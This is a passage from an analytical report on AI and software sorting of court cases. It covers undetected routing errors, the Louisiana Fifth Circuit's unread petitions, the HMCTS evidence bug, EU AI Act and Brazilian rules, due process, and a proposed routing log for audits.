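The total understates the errors by a factor of five. The breakdown is even more misleading, because it makes the court appear to serve people without lawyers best, when it makes twice as many mistakes in their cases. Appeal rates have the same weakness. Auditors found major defects in four of 100 California default judgments by rereading the files.

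Engstrom and colleagues observe that courts now use internal tools, some built on AI, for quality control they once left entirely to appeals. This is a sensible response to the weakness of appeals, but an internal check can use only the information the court has kept.

### What the docket leaves out

A docket normally shows one label for each filing. If an answer is labeled "correspondence", the software may have suggested that label and a clerk agreed, or the software may have applied it without review. A clerk may also have overridden the software's correct suggestion, or chosen the label without any suggestion. These errors need different fixes, but the docket entry looks the same in every case. An auditor who reopens the PDF can see that the label is wrong but cannot tell whether the software or the clerk needs retraining.

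Staff further along the process also see only what the system passes to them. A research attorney who reviews difficult debt claims never sees the difficult claims that the software classed as easy. The attorney may sincerely report that the sorting works well, since the cases that arrive tend to be difficult.

### Counting errors on the path not taken

A court that tries to judge its sorting by results faces the selective labels problem. It cannot count its errors because it never sees how a case would have turned out on a different path. In the standard example, bail, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

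Suppose software sends 200 of 1,000 requests for default judgment to an attorney for full review and the other 800 to a clerk for summary review, a quick check that the form is complete. The attorney finds 38 defective requests and the clerk finds four. Those records could mean that few of the 800 requests were defective, or that the clerk's check missed many that were.

| Route | Requests | Defective requests found | Really defective, if the software sorts well | Really defective, if it sorts at random |
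|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 200 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Summary review | 800 | 4 | 5 | 160 |

The court cannot tell whether the software sorts requests well unless it gives some of the 800 routine requests a full review. Full review found defects in 19% of the 200 requests sent to it, and the clerk found defects in 0.5% of the 800. If the clerk caught four out of five defective requests, the sorting was excellent. But the court could see the same figures if the software had picked the 200 at random. In that case, a fifth of the requests on each route would be defective, and the clerk would have missed 156 of 160. A check for completeness could easily miss that many, because a complete form can still describe a debt that is too old.

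The errors that the court can see can also lead it to make the wrong correction. In 162 of the 200 full reviews, the attorney found nothing, which looks like wasted effort. A manager short of staff might therefore send fewer requests to full review. The court would then find fewer defects, and claimants' paperwork might appear to have improved in the annual figures.

### A model that learns from its own labels

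A classifier's mistakes can become its training data. A court that retrains its software on recent filings may treat the labels in its records as correct. Some of those labels came from the software, and staff either accepted them or never checked them.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants a year answer debt claims with a handwritten letter, and the software labels every letter "correspondence". Staff change the label to "answer" on 100 of them, but the other 900 stay mislabeled in the records. A model retrained on these records assigns such letters a probability of about 0.9 of being correspondence. Because it picks the most likely category, it gives all of next year's letters the same wrong label.

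The corrections have changed only the model's confidence score. If the court's confidence threshold is 0.9, the letters now pass without review and nobody corrects them. The next version of the model then gives the wrong label a score close to 1. The software would have matched 90% of the labels in the court's final records in the first year and 100% in the second, even though it mislabelled every letter in both years.

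This example assumes that the model cannot tell the letters apart. If the 100 corrected ones shared a phrase such as "I dispute this debt", the model might learn to recognise at least that group. Retraining can also work well, as it apparently did in the Texas court where staff reviewed the software's decisions. It becomes risky when labels that nobody checked are treated as though a person had confirmed them.

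### Unread petitions in Louisiana

The best-documented failure of these checks did not involve software. From 1994 to 2007, the Louisiana Fifth Circuit, a state appeal court near New Orleans, denied prisoners' petitions in rulings that staff prepared and judges did not read. ProPublica published a full account in 2023.

The petitions came from prisoners without lawyers who were challenging their convictions or sentences. State law required a panel of three judges to review each one, but the judges agreed at a meeting that a panel would consider only "special or unusual" petitions and one judge, Edward Dufresne, would oversee the rest. The meeting took place on February 8, 1994, according to a later class action reported by Courthouse News. The minutes cover the change in two sentences, between a long debate about the computer system and a discussion about a photocopier.

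Dufresne's former law clerk told ProPublica that selecting a panel for every petition had become cumbersome. Yet the court had the lightest load of any appeal court in the state. It had received 235 such petitions the previous year, compared with 1,031 at the court that covers New Orleans.

Jerrold Peterson, the staff director, wrote 15 stock rulings for an assistant to cut and paste. Most were one or two sentences long and vague enough to fit a wide range of claims. Three judges let their names be used on the rulings, so each prisoner received what looked like a panel's decision. The court disposed of at least 5,000 petitions in this period. By 1999 it was charging $300 per petition, usually paid by local governments, while Louisiana courts generally charged $50. It collected at least $1.7 million. The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* (2019) describes this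 as defrauding local officials, because the court charged for a review it did not provide.

Prisoners did notice a pattern. Denials came back within days, while the state's other appeal courts took months, and the denials were identical except for names and dates. But when prisoners objected by filing again, their new petitions went to the same office. Ted Addison filed six petitions and Louie Schexnayder filed 11. Former employees said the arrangement was an open secret inside the courthouse.

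It came to light through Peterson. In May 2007 the judges dismissed him for trying to influence a case in favour of a defendant whose lawyer, Karla Baker, was close to him. He killed himself two days later, after writing to the judges, the state commission that investigates judicial misconduct and the *Times-Picayune* newspaper. He wrote that judges had signed his rulings "without so much as a glance".

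Even then, the prisoners did not find out for more than a year. The newspaper's first article left out the letter. The commission investigated, but its findings stayed sealed and had no public consequences. The court went back to three-judge panels within months without telling any of the people whose petitions it had rejected. They found out when Baker took the stock rulings and the 1994 minutes to the state penitentiary at Angola. Two prisoners filed the first challenge, and within three months the Louisiana Supreme Court had 299 petitions.

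The prisoners wanted judges from outside the Fifth Circuit to review their cases. The Supreme Court declined, citing the burden on other courts and the $200,000 it would cost to hire retired judges. In October 2008 it let the Fifth Circuit reconsider the petitions, using panels that excluded the judges named on the old rulings, and it later added another 155 petitions. No judge faced discipline, and three years later the Fifth Circuit reported that the denials had been correct, apart from a dozen procedural mistakes.

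A dozen mistakes in 454 prisoners' cases would be an error rate below 3%. The figure is weak evidence about the quality of the original rulings, because the judges were checking their own court's work and a serious error could have exposed their colleagues to discipline. It also covers only the prisoners who heard about the scheme and asked for a review.

ProPublica counts at least five exonerations in cases where the court had denied claims during those years. One was Nathan Brown, who argued in his petition that his trial lawyer should have insisted on a DNA test. On reconsideration, the Fifth Circuit attributed the lawyer's failure to trial strategy. Testing later identified another man as the attacker, and Brown left prison in 2014 after almost 17 years. A judge who had read the petition at the start might have denied it too, as the later panel did. But Brown had asked in it for the test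 that eventually cleared him, and by Peterson's account no judge had looked at it.

Federal review did not help either, because a 1996 law makes federal judges defer to state rulings in all but the narrowest circumstances. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Schexnayder's case. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the refusal because of technical problems with his original federal petition, but she thought the Fifth Circuit's reconsideration raised "serious due process concerns". Her statement, published by FindLaw, describes a secret policy that lasted 13 years.

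The Louisiana judges adopted their policy on purpose, whereas most classification errors are accidents. People have less reason to hide an accident, but many insiders in Louisiana knew about the policy, and one of them eventually wrote it down. If a classifier sent a group of petitions to the wrong queue, there might be no insider who knew. Apart from the judges' intent, the Louisiana practice needed only organisational conditions: a low-priority category of case, stock text, a signature that implied review, and complaints that led back to the same desk.

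### Missing evidence in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a fault in the case-management software of HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) hid evidence from the people deciding cases. The Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which hears appeals about benefits, seems to have been the worst affected.

A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* attributes the fault to the way some services interacted with a shared database, which could hide documents and data fields from view. HMCTS identified the problem in 2023. According to the Law Gazette, it is thought to have arisen between 2020 and January 2025, when HMCTS corrected the code.

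In August 2025, BBC News' *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* disclosed a leaked internal report on the tribunal's data. After an employee made a formal whistleblowing complaint, a senior IT professional from the Prison Service led the investigation and interviewed 15 witnesses. The report found that technical staff had given warnings from 2019 onwards and that HMCTS had taken several years to react. Managers had not told judges and lawyers because they thought doing so would cause more harm than good. The report found that nobody knew whether any case had gone the wrong way, because HMCTS had never investigated fully.

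Other claims in the BBC's account are allegations by unnamed HMCTS staff. They said that judges must have ruled on incomplete evidence and that managers had a "culture of cover-ups". They also said that a separate fault had removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family cases, including some child protection cases. HMCTS replied that the parties and judges in those cases always had the documents they needed. It also said its own investigation had found no evidence that the technical problems affected any outcome.

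That investigation was narrow. A briefing from March 2024 shows that HMCTS had first rated harm to case outcomes as "very likely". A team then looked at part of the tribunal's caseload from the latest three months, identified 609 cases with possible problems and examined 109 of them. It judged that one had a "potentially significant impact". HMCTS decided that the risk was low and further checks were unnecessary, partly because it reasoned that staff would spot and correct anomalies during their normal work.

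This reasoning assumes that the ordinary checks work, which was the point in doubt. A judge whose screen omits a medical report sees a slightly shorter file with no sign of the gap, and is unlikely to notice unless someone mentions the report or another document refers to it. HMCTS says the missing documents were also available elsewhere, for example in the parties' own bundles of papers. *Tribunals service covered up bug that destroyed social security appeal evidence*, from the claimant advice site Benefits and Work, argues that this protection is weaker in benefit appeals because most appellants have no representative. The argument isn't based on measurement, but it fits the way such hearings work, since an appellant who posted a doctor's letter months ago has little reason to ask whether the judge can see it.

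After the leak, HMCTS widened its checks to cover the full period affected, about 700,000 cases. In October, Sackman (2025) reported in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* on a first sample of 455 potentially affected cases. In one, a judge confirmed that a missing document could have changed the outcome. HMCTS offered the parties the chance to ask for a new hearing.

One case in 455 is a low rate, which counts in HMCTS's favour, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.2%. The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* applied the sample's rate to all 700,000 cases and arrived at about 1,500. That calculation is unsound because HMCTS already had reason to suspect the 455 cases. If, hypothetically, 20,000 of the 700,000 were under similar suspicion, the same rate would give about 44.

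HMCTS had checked hundreds of thousands of appeals by November, according to *The IT bug that's caused chaos in the courts* (Harte and Navanayagam, 2025). That month its chief executive apologised for not telling ministers and judges about the bug sooner (BBC News, *Courts boss apologises for not escalating IT bug to ministers sooner*, 2025). The minister had promised that Parliament's Justice Committee would receive a final count when the work ended. The chief executive wrote to the committee about the checks in March 2026 (Goodwin, *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026).

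The wider check happened because an employee complained and someone leaked the report. As in Louisiana, the information came from insiders, and appeals by the people affected do not appear to have contributed.

### North Carolina, and the search for an AI case

North Carolina began introducing eCourts, a case-management and filing system from Tyler Technologies, in four counties in February 2023. That May, people who had spent time in jail filed a proposed class action in federal court, *Chaplin v. Rowe*. They alleged that problems with the system, and with the way officials introduced it, had kept people in jail after they should have been released and had led to arrests on warrants that were no longer valid.

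If the allegations are true, these errors were easy to notice, because someone still in a cell after a judge has ordered their release knows that something has gone wrong and has a strong reason to sue. But a cardholder whose answer is in the wrong file may know only that they lost.

The English fault lay in how programs exchanged data with a database, and the North Carolina claims concern the introduction of a new case-management system. Neither case concerned AI classification. There appears to be no published account of an AI classifier changing who won a case by sending a filing to the wrong place.

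There may be no documented case because serious errors are rare, since many courts began with simple documents and kept staff involved. Such errors may also occur without anyone tracing them to the software. Both explanations are reasonable, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence of how often these errors happen.

A routing error would be hard to find in England's civil courts. HMCTS's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) says that a correspondence tool at the national centre for civil claims now automatically triages at least 70% of emails. Like the American vendors' figures, this percentage does not measure accuracy. If the tool sent 1% of a million emails to the wrong team, 10,000 people would wait longer for a reply, and most would probably blame the usual backlog.

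HMCTS has safeguards for defences waiting to be processed. According to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament, staff give priority to paper defences and return claimants' requests for default judgment when a defence has come in. One online system also allows extra time to check for paper replies. These steps should help when a defence is in the right queue but unprocessed. They are less likely to help when someone has attached it to the wrong claim, because a search under the correct claim number would not find it.

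In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the Ministry of Justice collects data on lost filings and document-handling errors in County Court civil cases. Sackman (2026), in *County Courts*, replied that the ministry does not hold this information centrally and that the question's terms were too broad for a reliable answer. Without such data, a defendant whose reply was lost or mishandled is likely to appear in the statistics as someone who never replied.

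## What the law requires of automated case sorting

Few laws deal specifically with case sorting. Most either regulate AI according to what a court uses it for, or guarantee a fair hearing and leave judges to decide what that means for how cases are labelled or queued. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, and its requirements for a sorting tool depend almost entirely on whether the tool counts as "high-risk".

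### Where the AI Act draws the line

Courts may use high-risk systems, but both the courts and the companies that supply the systems take on extra duties. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and point 8 covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect individual cases, such as removing names from rulings.

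Under Article 6(3), a supplier can claim an exemption for a tool that falls under point 8 if the tool does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

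A tool cannot be exempt if it profiles people, that is, if it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour, health or reliability.

The Act applies only to AI, and recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed table like the one that assigns tracks in Hillsborough County would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it affects every civil case in the court.

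The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies these provisions to specific court tools. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 June, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

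Under the draft, adding a human check does not take a tool out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on the tool's intended purpose. Splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts does not take it out either if the parts together influence individual decisions, because the Commission assesses them as one system.

### Docketing, priority, themes and templates

The table applies the draft to the kinds of sorting that courts use. The Commission gives no example of a tool that ranks cases by urgency or matches appeals to numbered themes, so those two rows are inferences from its general reasoning.

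| What the AI tool does | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a new claim by type | Exempt | It also recommends whether the claim is admissible |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialism, workload and holidays | Not high-risk | It also assesses whether a panel should hear the case |
| Ranks cases by urgency | Depends on what it assesses | It judges the facts of each case |
| Groups similar cases | Exempt | It also suggests text for the ruling |
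| Matches an appeal to a theme from its facts | High-risk | It only searches by keyword or area of law |
| Drafts a payment order | High-risk | The draft offers no exemption |

The European Commission accepts that a classifier which reads a claim and labels it "contract" or "inheritance" could be interpreting facts and law. It would still exempt the classifier, because labelling is a narrow procedural task that comes before the real assessment. Software that flags incomplete forms for return can also be exempt. Software that goes beyond technical checks and recommends whether a claim is admissible is not exempt, even if court staff review the recommendation.

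This reasoning covers what the software does with a claim, but not how the label is used afterwards under the court's rules. In the earlier example of the driver whose brakes failed, the label "simple" limited her to one expert and probably made her lose the case. A court could argue that the label was only preparatory. The driver could answer that the exemptions are for tools with no material influence on the outcome, and that the Commission wants them read narrowly. Her argument seems stronger where a label automatically restricts evidence, but the draft does not address that situation.

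The Commission's view that matching cases to judges is ancillary is also open to question. In England and Wales, the practice direction on listing treats decisions about timing and priority as judicial. Germany's constitution guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", so German courts must fix in advance the rules that determine who hears a case. A faulty assignment there can violate the constitution, which makes assignment hard to describe as purely administrative. The draft does recognise that a tool may become high-risk if it assesses whether a case needs one judge or several, a choice the Louisiana court made without software for its prisoners' petitions.

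Priority scores are harder to classify. A tool that orders cases by age or expected length resembles the assignment tool, but one that estimates how much a delay would harm a witness has to evaluate the facts of the case. If that brings it under point 8, an exemption is unlikely, because the Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task and does not treat a specific evaluation of a case as preparatory. If the tool also predicts how a particular person will behave or cope, it may be profiling that person, which rules out an exemption.

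A supplier could reply that Annex III is a complete list. It expressly includes AI that sets priorities for emergency services, but the entry on courts does not mention priorities. That argument is reasonable for a scheduling program but less convincing for a score that depends on the contents of the file.

For repetitive cases, the Commission would exempt a tool that only extracts facts and groups similar claims. If the same system also searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning and suggests text for the ruling, the whole system is high-risk. A tool like Brazil's VICTOR, which suggests the theme whose ruling will govern an appeal, would probably also be high-risk in a European court, because choosing a precedent by analysing the facts counts as help with applying the law.

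The clearest example is that a system which drafts orders for payment from structured data and legal templates is high-risk even when nobody disputes the debt. This is sensible because a judge or clerk is least likely to hear an objection to the draft in undisputed claims.

Whether a tool is exempt also depends on when it is used. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists unanswered factual questions can be exempt, because the judge has already done the work. A tool like the California Default Assistant, which recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" before anyone decides, would probably be high-risk. Research on anchoring supports this distinction, because a judge who has already written a decision cannot have started from the software's answer.

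The supplier initially decides whether its own tool is exempt. It must record its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. Amendments made in 2026 keep the registration duty but reduce the information required, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Regulators can ask for the supplier's reasoning, order changes, and penalize the supplier if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. A litigant might learn from the database that a tool exists, but not how it sorted a particular case.

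### What high-risk status brings, and when

The AI Act's high-risk rules for courts do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act just before most of it took effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

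The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. Suppliers that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one relevant standard, on quality management. A court that buys a tool now therefore knows when the duties will start but has little official detail on how to meet them.

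Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. The court that uses it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. The court must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A public body must assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

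Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. In a European version of the $2,200 debt claim, the cardholder could ask about software that drafted the judgment. Article 86 would not cover an exempt program that labelled the cardholder's answer "correspondence", even if that label caused the damage.

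The minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short, because a defendant may not learn of a default judgment until more than six months after the software handled the papers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that anyone will be able to enforce it.

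### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier first object that Article 14 places the duty on the supplier, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the court decides how many cases each clerk must handle, how much training clerks receive and whether they have time to open the file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, which requires users of high-risk systems to choose competent overseers and support them, should be read as giving courts a matching duty. This duty is not explicit in the Act.

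A supplier may also treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. But if awareness must be effective, someone has to prove when it has not been. One wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, since a careful clerk could have made the same mistake. Psychologists normally detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, and repeating a court's work under experimental conditions would be slow and expensive. The most practical evidence would be an expert's review of the records, including whether the timing of successive decisions suggests that staff were paying attention.

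The expert also needs to know what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nothing outside the legal process can test whether a judicial decision is correct, because the only way to check one procedure is with another.

These objections are strong for rulings but weaker for routine sorting. A court makes thousands of similar sorting decisions, so an auditor would have plenty of data. Many of these decisions also have fairly clear answers, such as whether the cardholder's letter responds to the claim, so an auditor could count how often clerks accepted suggestions that were plainly wrong. But the Commission would exempt these sorting tools, so the duty probably does not apply where it is easiest to test. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exemptions for a similar reason. People can rely too heavily on a tool that is only meant to support them, yet Article 14 protects them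 only if the tool is high-risk.

A strict duty could also lead suppliers to encourage people to reject suggestions too often, because the Act lists excessive trust as a danger but not excessive distrust. As the earlier calculations showed, staff who override too many correct suggestions can leave a court with more errors than the software would make alone. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. Such standards would be easier to enforce than a requirement of awareness, since an inspector can check a clerk's workload or the design of a screen.

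EU data protection law may cover some of what the AI Act does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as such a decision because the lender's final choice depended decisively on it. If clerks almost always accept an automated recommendation, a litigant could make the same argument. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a court could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The *SCHUFA* argument fits a draft judgment better than a case-type label, because the label's legal effect may appear only months later.

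### Rules in Brazil, the Council of Europe and California

Brazil's rules are written specifically for courts and are already in force. The National Council of Justice issued Resolution 615 on 11 March 2025, with a 120-day transition period. Ferrari and colleagues describe it as binding, with stricter controls for tools that could do more harm to people's rights. Their account is favourable, but Ferrari, a federal judge, helped draft the resolution.

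The resolution's annex treats the classification and grouping of cases as low risk if a person supervises the work. It does the same for tools that find relevant binding precedents or prepare supporting text for a judge. Brazil therefore treats theme matching and drafting more leniently than the European Commission does, but its general duties are wider. Courts must register every AI tool on a national platform called Sinapses, and outputs must be explainable, verifiable and open to challenge. When generative AI helps to write a ruling, the judge may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use.

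Resolution 615 also bans some uses of AI outright. According to Ferrari and colleagues, AI may not classify or rank people in ways that affect their access to legal rights. A priority score ranks cases rather than people, but the difference is small if a tenant's place in the queue depends on a score for her personal vulnerability and a low score means she is evicted before her hearing.

CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, has taken the strongest position on disclosure. Its 2018 ethical charter recommends telling people clearly when AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and allowing them to object and have a court hear the case directly. Taken literally, these recommendations would cover a classifier that labels a claim on arrival. Neither the charter nor UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts is binding.

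*Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Lopes, 2025) lists triage and case allocation among the administrative tasks for which courts first used AI. The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, and Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time, with no exception for delays that begin in an administrative queue. A litigant would still have to show that the delay in their case was unreasonable, and a low priority score would not prove that.

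California regulates a type of technology rather than a type of use. Since September 2025, Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court has required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on confidentiality, discrimination, accuracy and disclosure. The disclosure duty covers work provided to the public that consists entirely of AI output, so it would not apply to most of the drafts in the Learned Hand pilots. The rule covers a language model that selects a label for a case but seems to exclude a traditional classifier that only selects the same label, even though the effect on the litigant is identical. SB 574, a California bill on how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI, does not address how courts sort cases.

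| Rules | Treatment of case sorting | Records | Telling the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Labelling mostly exempt; drafts high-risk | Logs for high-risk systems; registration for exempt ones | Required for high-risk systems that help decide about people |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Low risk if a person supervises | National registration; internal record of AI-assisted rulings | Optional for AI-assisted rulings |
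| CEPEJ's charter, not binding | Covered if AI processes the case | General principle of transparency | Recommended, with a right to object |
| California's Rule 10.430 | Covered only if the AI is generative | Left largely to each court's policy | Required if AI produced the whole public document |

None of the binding rules in the table clearly requires a court to tell litigants that software classified their case. India's draft regulations could be even less strict, because they might exempt certified tools from human checks.

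### When due process forbids sorting, and when it may require it

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so an American litigant who objects to automated sorting may have to rely on the Constitution. A state may not take someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare benefits, the Supreme Court described the traditional elements of a fair procedure, which include notice, an opportunity to be heard and a reasoned decision by someone neutral. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

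- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under existing procedures, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Engstrom and colleagues argue that some ways of managing cases may violate due process and that others may be constitutionally required. The violation is easiest to see when sorting prevents a court from hearing someone. If the cardholder answers the $2,200 claim on time but the software misfiles the answer and the court enters a default judgment, the cardholder has lost without a hearing. The court may not have meant to ignore the answer, but it can hardly say that it considered the defence.

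A second problem arises if the person who is supposed to decide a case never considers it. Engstrom and colleagues cite *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which the Supreme Court held that the officer who decides must hear the case. The Louisiana judges whose names appeared on rulings they had not read are an extreme example. A judge who spends two minutes on a file before signing an automated draft is harder to condemn, because that judge at least had a chance to reject the draft.

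Correct sorting under a harsh rule is harder to challenge. A litigant on a fast track still gets notice and a hearing, so they have to argue that the track causes too many wrong decisions. Showing this takes evidence from many cases, which an individual litigant rarely has.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that the Constitution may require automated sorting. California law forbids a court to enter a default judgment for a debt buyer without certain documents, whether or not the defendant responds. Courts often fail to notice when these documents are missing. If rigorous tests had shown that an inexpensive AI tool could detect such omissions accurately, Engstrom and colleagues argue, *Mathews* would require a court to use it.

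Suppose a court enters 10,000 of these judgments a year and 4% have major defects, the rate in the California audit described earlier. A tool that caught 80% of the 400 defective judgments would prevent 320. At $2,200 each, that would protect defendants from about $704,000 in wrongful judgments. If the tool flagged 1,000 files and an attorney spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 167 hours, so on these figures the safeguard is easily worth its cost.

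The weak point of the constitutional argument is its reliance on 80% accuracy, which Engstrom and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. In the simulation, the AI assistant helped law students catch only slightly more defects. A court that currently rejects almost no claims might gain much more, but it would have to test the assistant with its own attorneys to show that.

There is also a legal objection that due process traditionally gives people an opportunity to defend themselves, and someone who ignores a properly served claim has had one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the opportunity means little to people who cannot use it. They cite *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), which concerned a father without a lawyer who was jailed for not paying child support. The Supreme Court did not require the state to provide a lawyer, but it did look for other safeguards, such as a form to collect financial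 information and a judge who used it. They also cite an Illinois case in which the state's highest court required judges to examine whether a parent was unfit even if the parent did not contest it.

In 1975 Judge Henry Friendly suggested that judges in some types of high-volume cases should investigate rather than rely on the parties to present everything. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had already argued that due process in welfare cases should include systems that find errors, identify their causes and correct them. On that view, a fair procedure would include checking how a court sorts its cases, and the court could not treat those checks as an optional management task.

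A test based on accuracy could justify more automation than its supporters want. Engstrom and colleagues imagine a tool that decides eviction cases more accurately and cheaply than brief trials do. The *Mathews* test would seem to support replacing the trials, but tenants would lose the chance to speak to a judge. Many lawyers think this chance has value even if it does not change the result, because it treats the tenant as someone whose account matters.

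Research on perceptions of fairness partly supports them. Lopes reviews studies in which people accepted unfavourable decisions more readily if they thought the procedure was fair, and a chance to present their side was an important reason. But reactions to AI vary. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which Black participants rated courts that used AI as more legitimate and fair than White and Hispanic participants did. These studies cannot show how people react to sorting they never hear about. Telling people about the sorting might lower their trust in a court, but that would be a poor reason to keep it from them.

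### The case for leaving administration to the courts

Court administrators can argue that litigants should be able to challenge a judgment that sorting made unfair but, in most cases, not the sorting itself. The US Supreme Court recognised in *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936) that courts have an inherent power to manage their dockets. Litigants generally have no right to a particular judge or hearing date. In *Olim v. Wakinekona* (1983), a case about the transfer of a prisoner, the Court also held that due process does not protect an expectation of receiving a certain procedure by itself.

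The practical argument against a right to contest every label is at least as strong. Palm Beach County's software handles about 12,000 filings a week. If parties contested 1% of the results and each dispute took half an hour, staff would spend 60 hours a week on them. Parties with lawyers would probably bring most of the challenges, so the right could help debt buyers more than the people they sue. Courts also need to change their schedules quickly when a judge falls ill or filings surge, and they may stop experimenting if every adjustment leads to litigation.

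These are good reasons not to hold a hearing over each label, but weaker reasons to keep the rules secret. Engstrom and colleagues regard assignment protocols, staff manuals and performance targets as a kind of internal law, because they guide decisions even without formal rule-making. A court can publish such rules without letting anyone delay a case.

Waiting until judgment also works only if the litigant can find out what happened and still undo it. An appeal is not an adequate remedy for a tenant who loses her home before the hearing, or for a cardholder who does not know that the court misfiled the answer. Courts could keep their flexibility for ordinary scheduling and still give notice when a label removes a hearing, restricts evidence or uses up a right, as *Castro* already requires when a federal judge relabels a prisoner's motion.

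## How routing decisions can be logged and checked

A court can correct a wrong label, or tell a litigant about it, only if it can find out how the filing got that label. Docket entries rarely contain that information, so a court that sorts cases with software needs a routing log that records what the software suggested for each filing, what input it used, and what staff then did. Even a complete log cannot show whether a label was right. People have to check that by re-sorting a random selection of filings, which auditors call an audit sample.

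### What a routing log records

The DC Courts' *AI Strategic Planning Roadmap* (2025), prepared with the National Center for State Courts, advises the courts to require suppliers to provide audit logs and a way to challenge or verify the software's outputs. It doesn't specify what the logs should contain. The table below proposes minimum contents, with invented entries for the cardholder's handwritten answer to the $2,200 claim, an answer the software labelled "correspondence".

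| Field | What the court records | Entry for the cardholder's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input version | The scanned page and the text the software extracted from it | Text contains the printed address and case number, but no handwriting |
| Model version | The release of the classifier or rule table in use that day | Release 4.2, in use since 16 February |
| Suggested label | The software's first and second choices | "Correspondence", then "answer" |
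| Score | The probability of each | 0.91 and 0.06 |
| Threshold | The cut-off for automated acceptance | 0.90 (0.95 until 16 February) |
| Staff action | Who accepted or overrode the suggestion, if anyone saw it | Nobody saw it |
| Time spent | How long a reviewer had the document open | None |
| Later corrections | Each change of label, with the date and reason | Changed to "answer" on 14 July, after the cardholder phoned |
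| Final outcome | How the case ended, and who decided it | Default judgment by a clerk on 20 April; set aside on 3 August |

An auditor with only the docket would learn just that the letter counted as correspondence until July. The log narrows down the cause. No clerk saw the letter, so training clerks better would not have helped. Retraining the classifier might not have helped either, because the text it received lacked the words that made the letter an answer. The fault was in the text recognition. The old threshold would have sent the letter to a clerk, who might have caught the error, but the new one did not.

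The court can also use the log to find other people with the same problem. For example, it could search for scanned letters that release 4.2 labelled "correspondence", with scores from 0.90 to 0.95, in cases that ended in default. If the search finds 140 letters, a clerk who spends 2.15 minutes on each can read them in about five hours. Without the log, the court would have to reread all its correspondence or wait for more defendants to phone.

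Fixed rules also need version numbers. A record of versions would have made it possible to identify the visa applications whose colour rating changed while the Home Office's tool was missing a question.

The time field, which records how long a document was open, is the easiest to misread. A document may stay open while a clerk answers the phone, and staff who know managers watch the figure can leave screens open on purpose. A single short review means little, but if half of a team's acceptances take under three seconds, staff cannot be reading those documents.

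A busy court produces too many log entries for anyone to read them all, so a log can easily go unused. To prevent this, the court can run a few regular searches, such as one for labels that staff changed after a default judgment, and name a person who must act on the results. The log can also help the court test changes to a model. DC Courts' roadmap says suppliers should disclose planned changes in advance and let the court test them. A court could run a new release on last month's filings and read the ones whose labels change.

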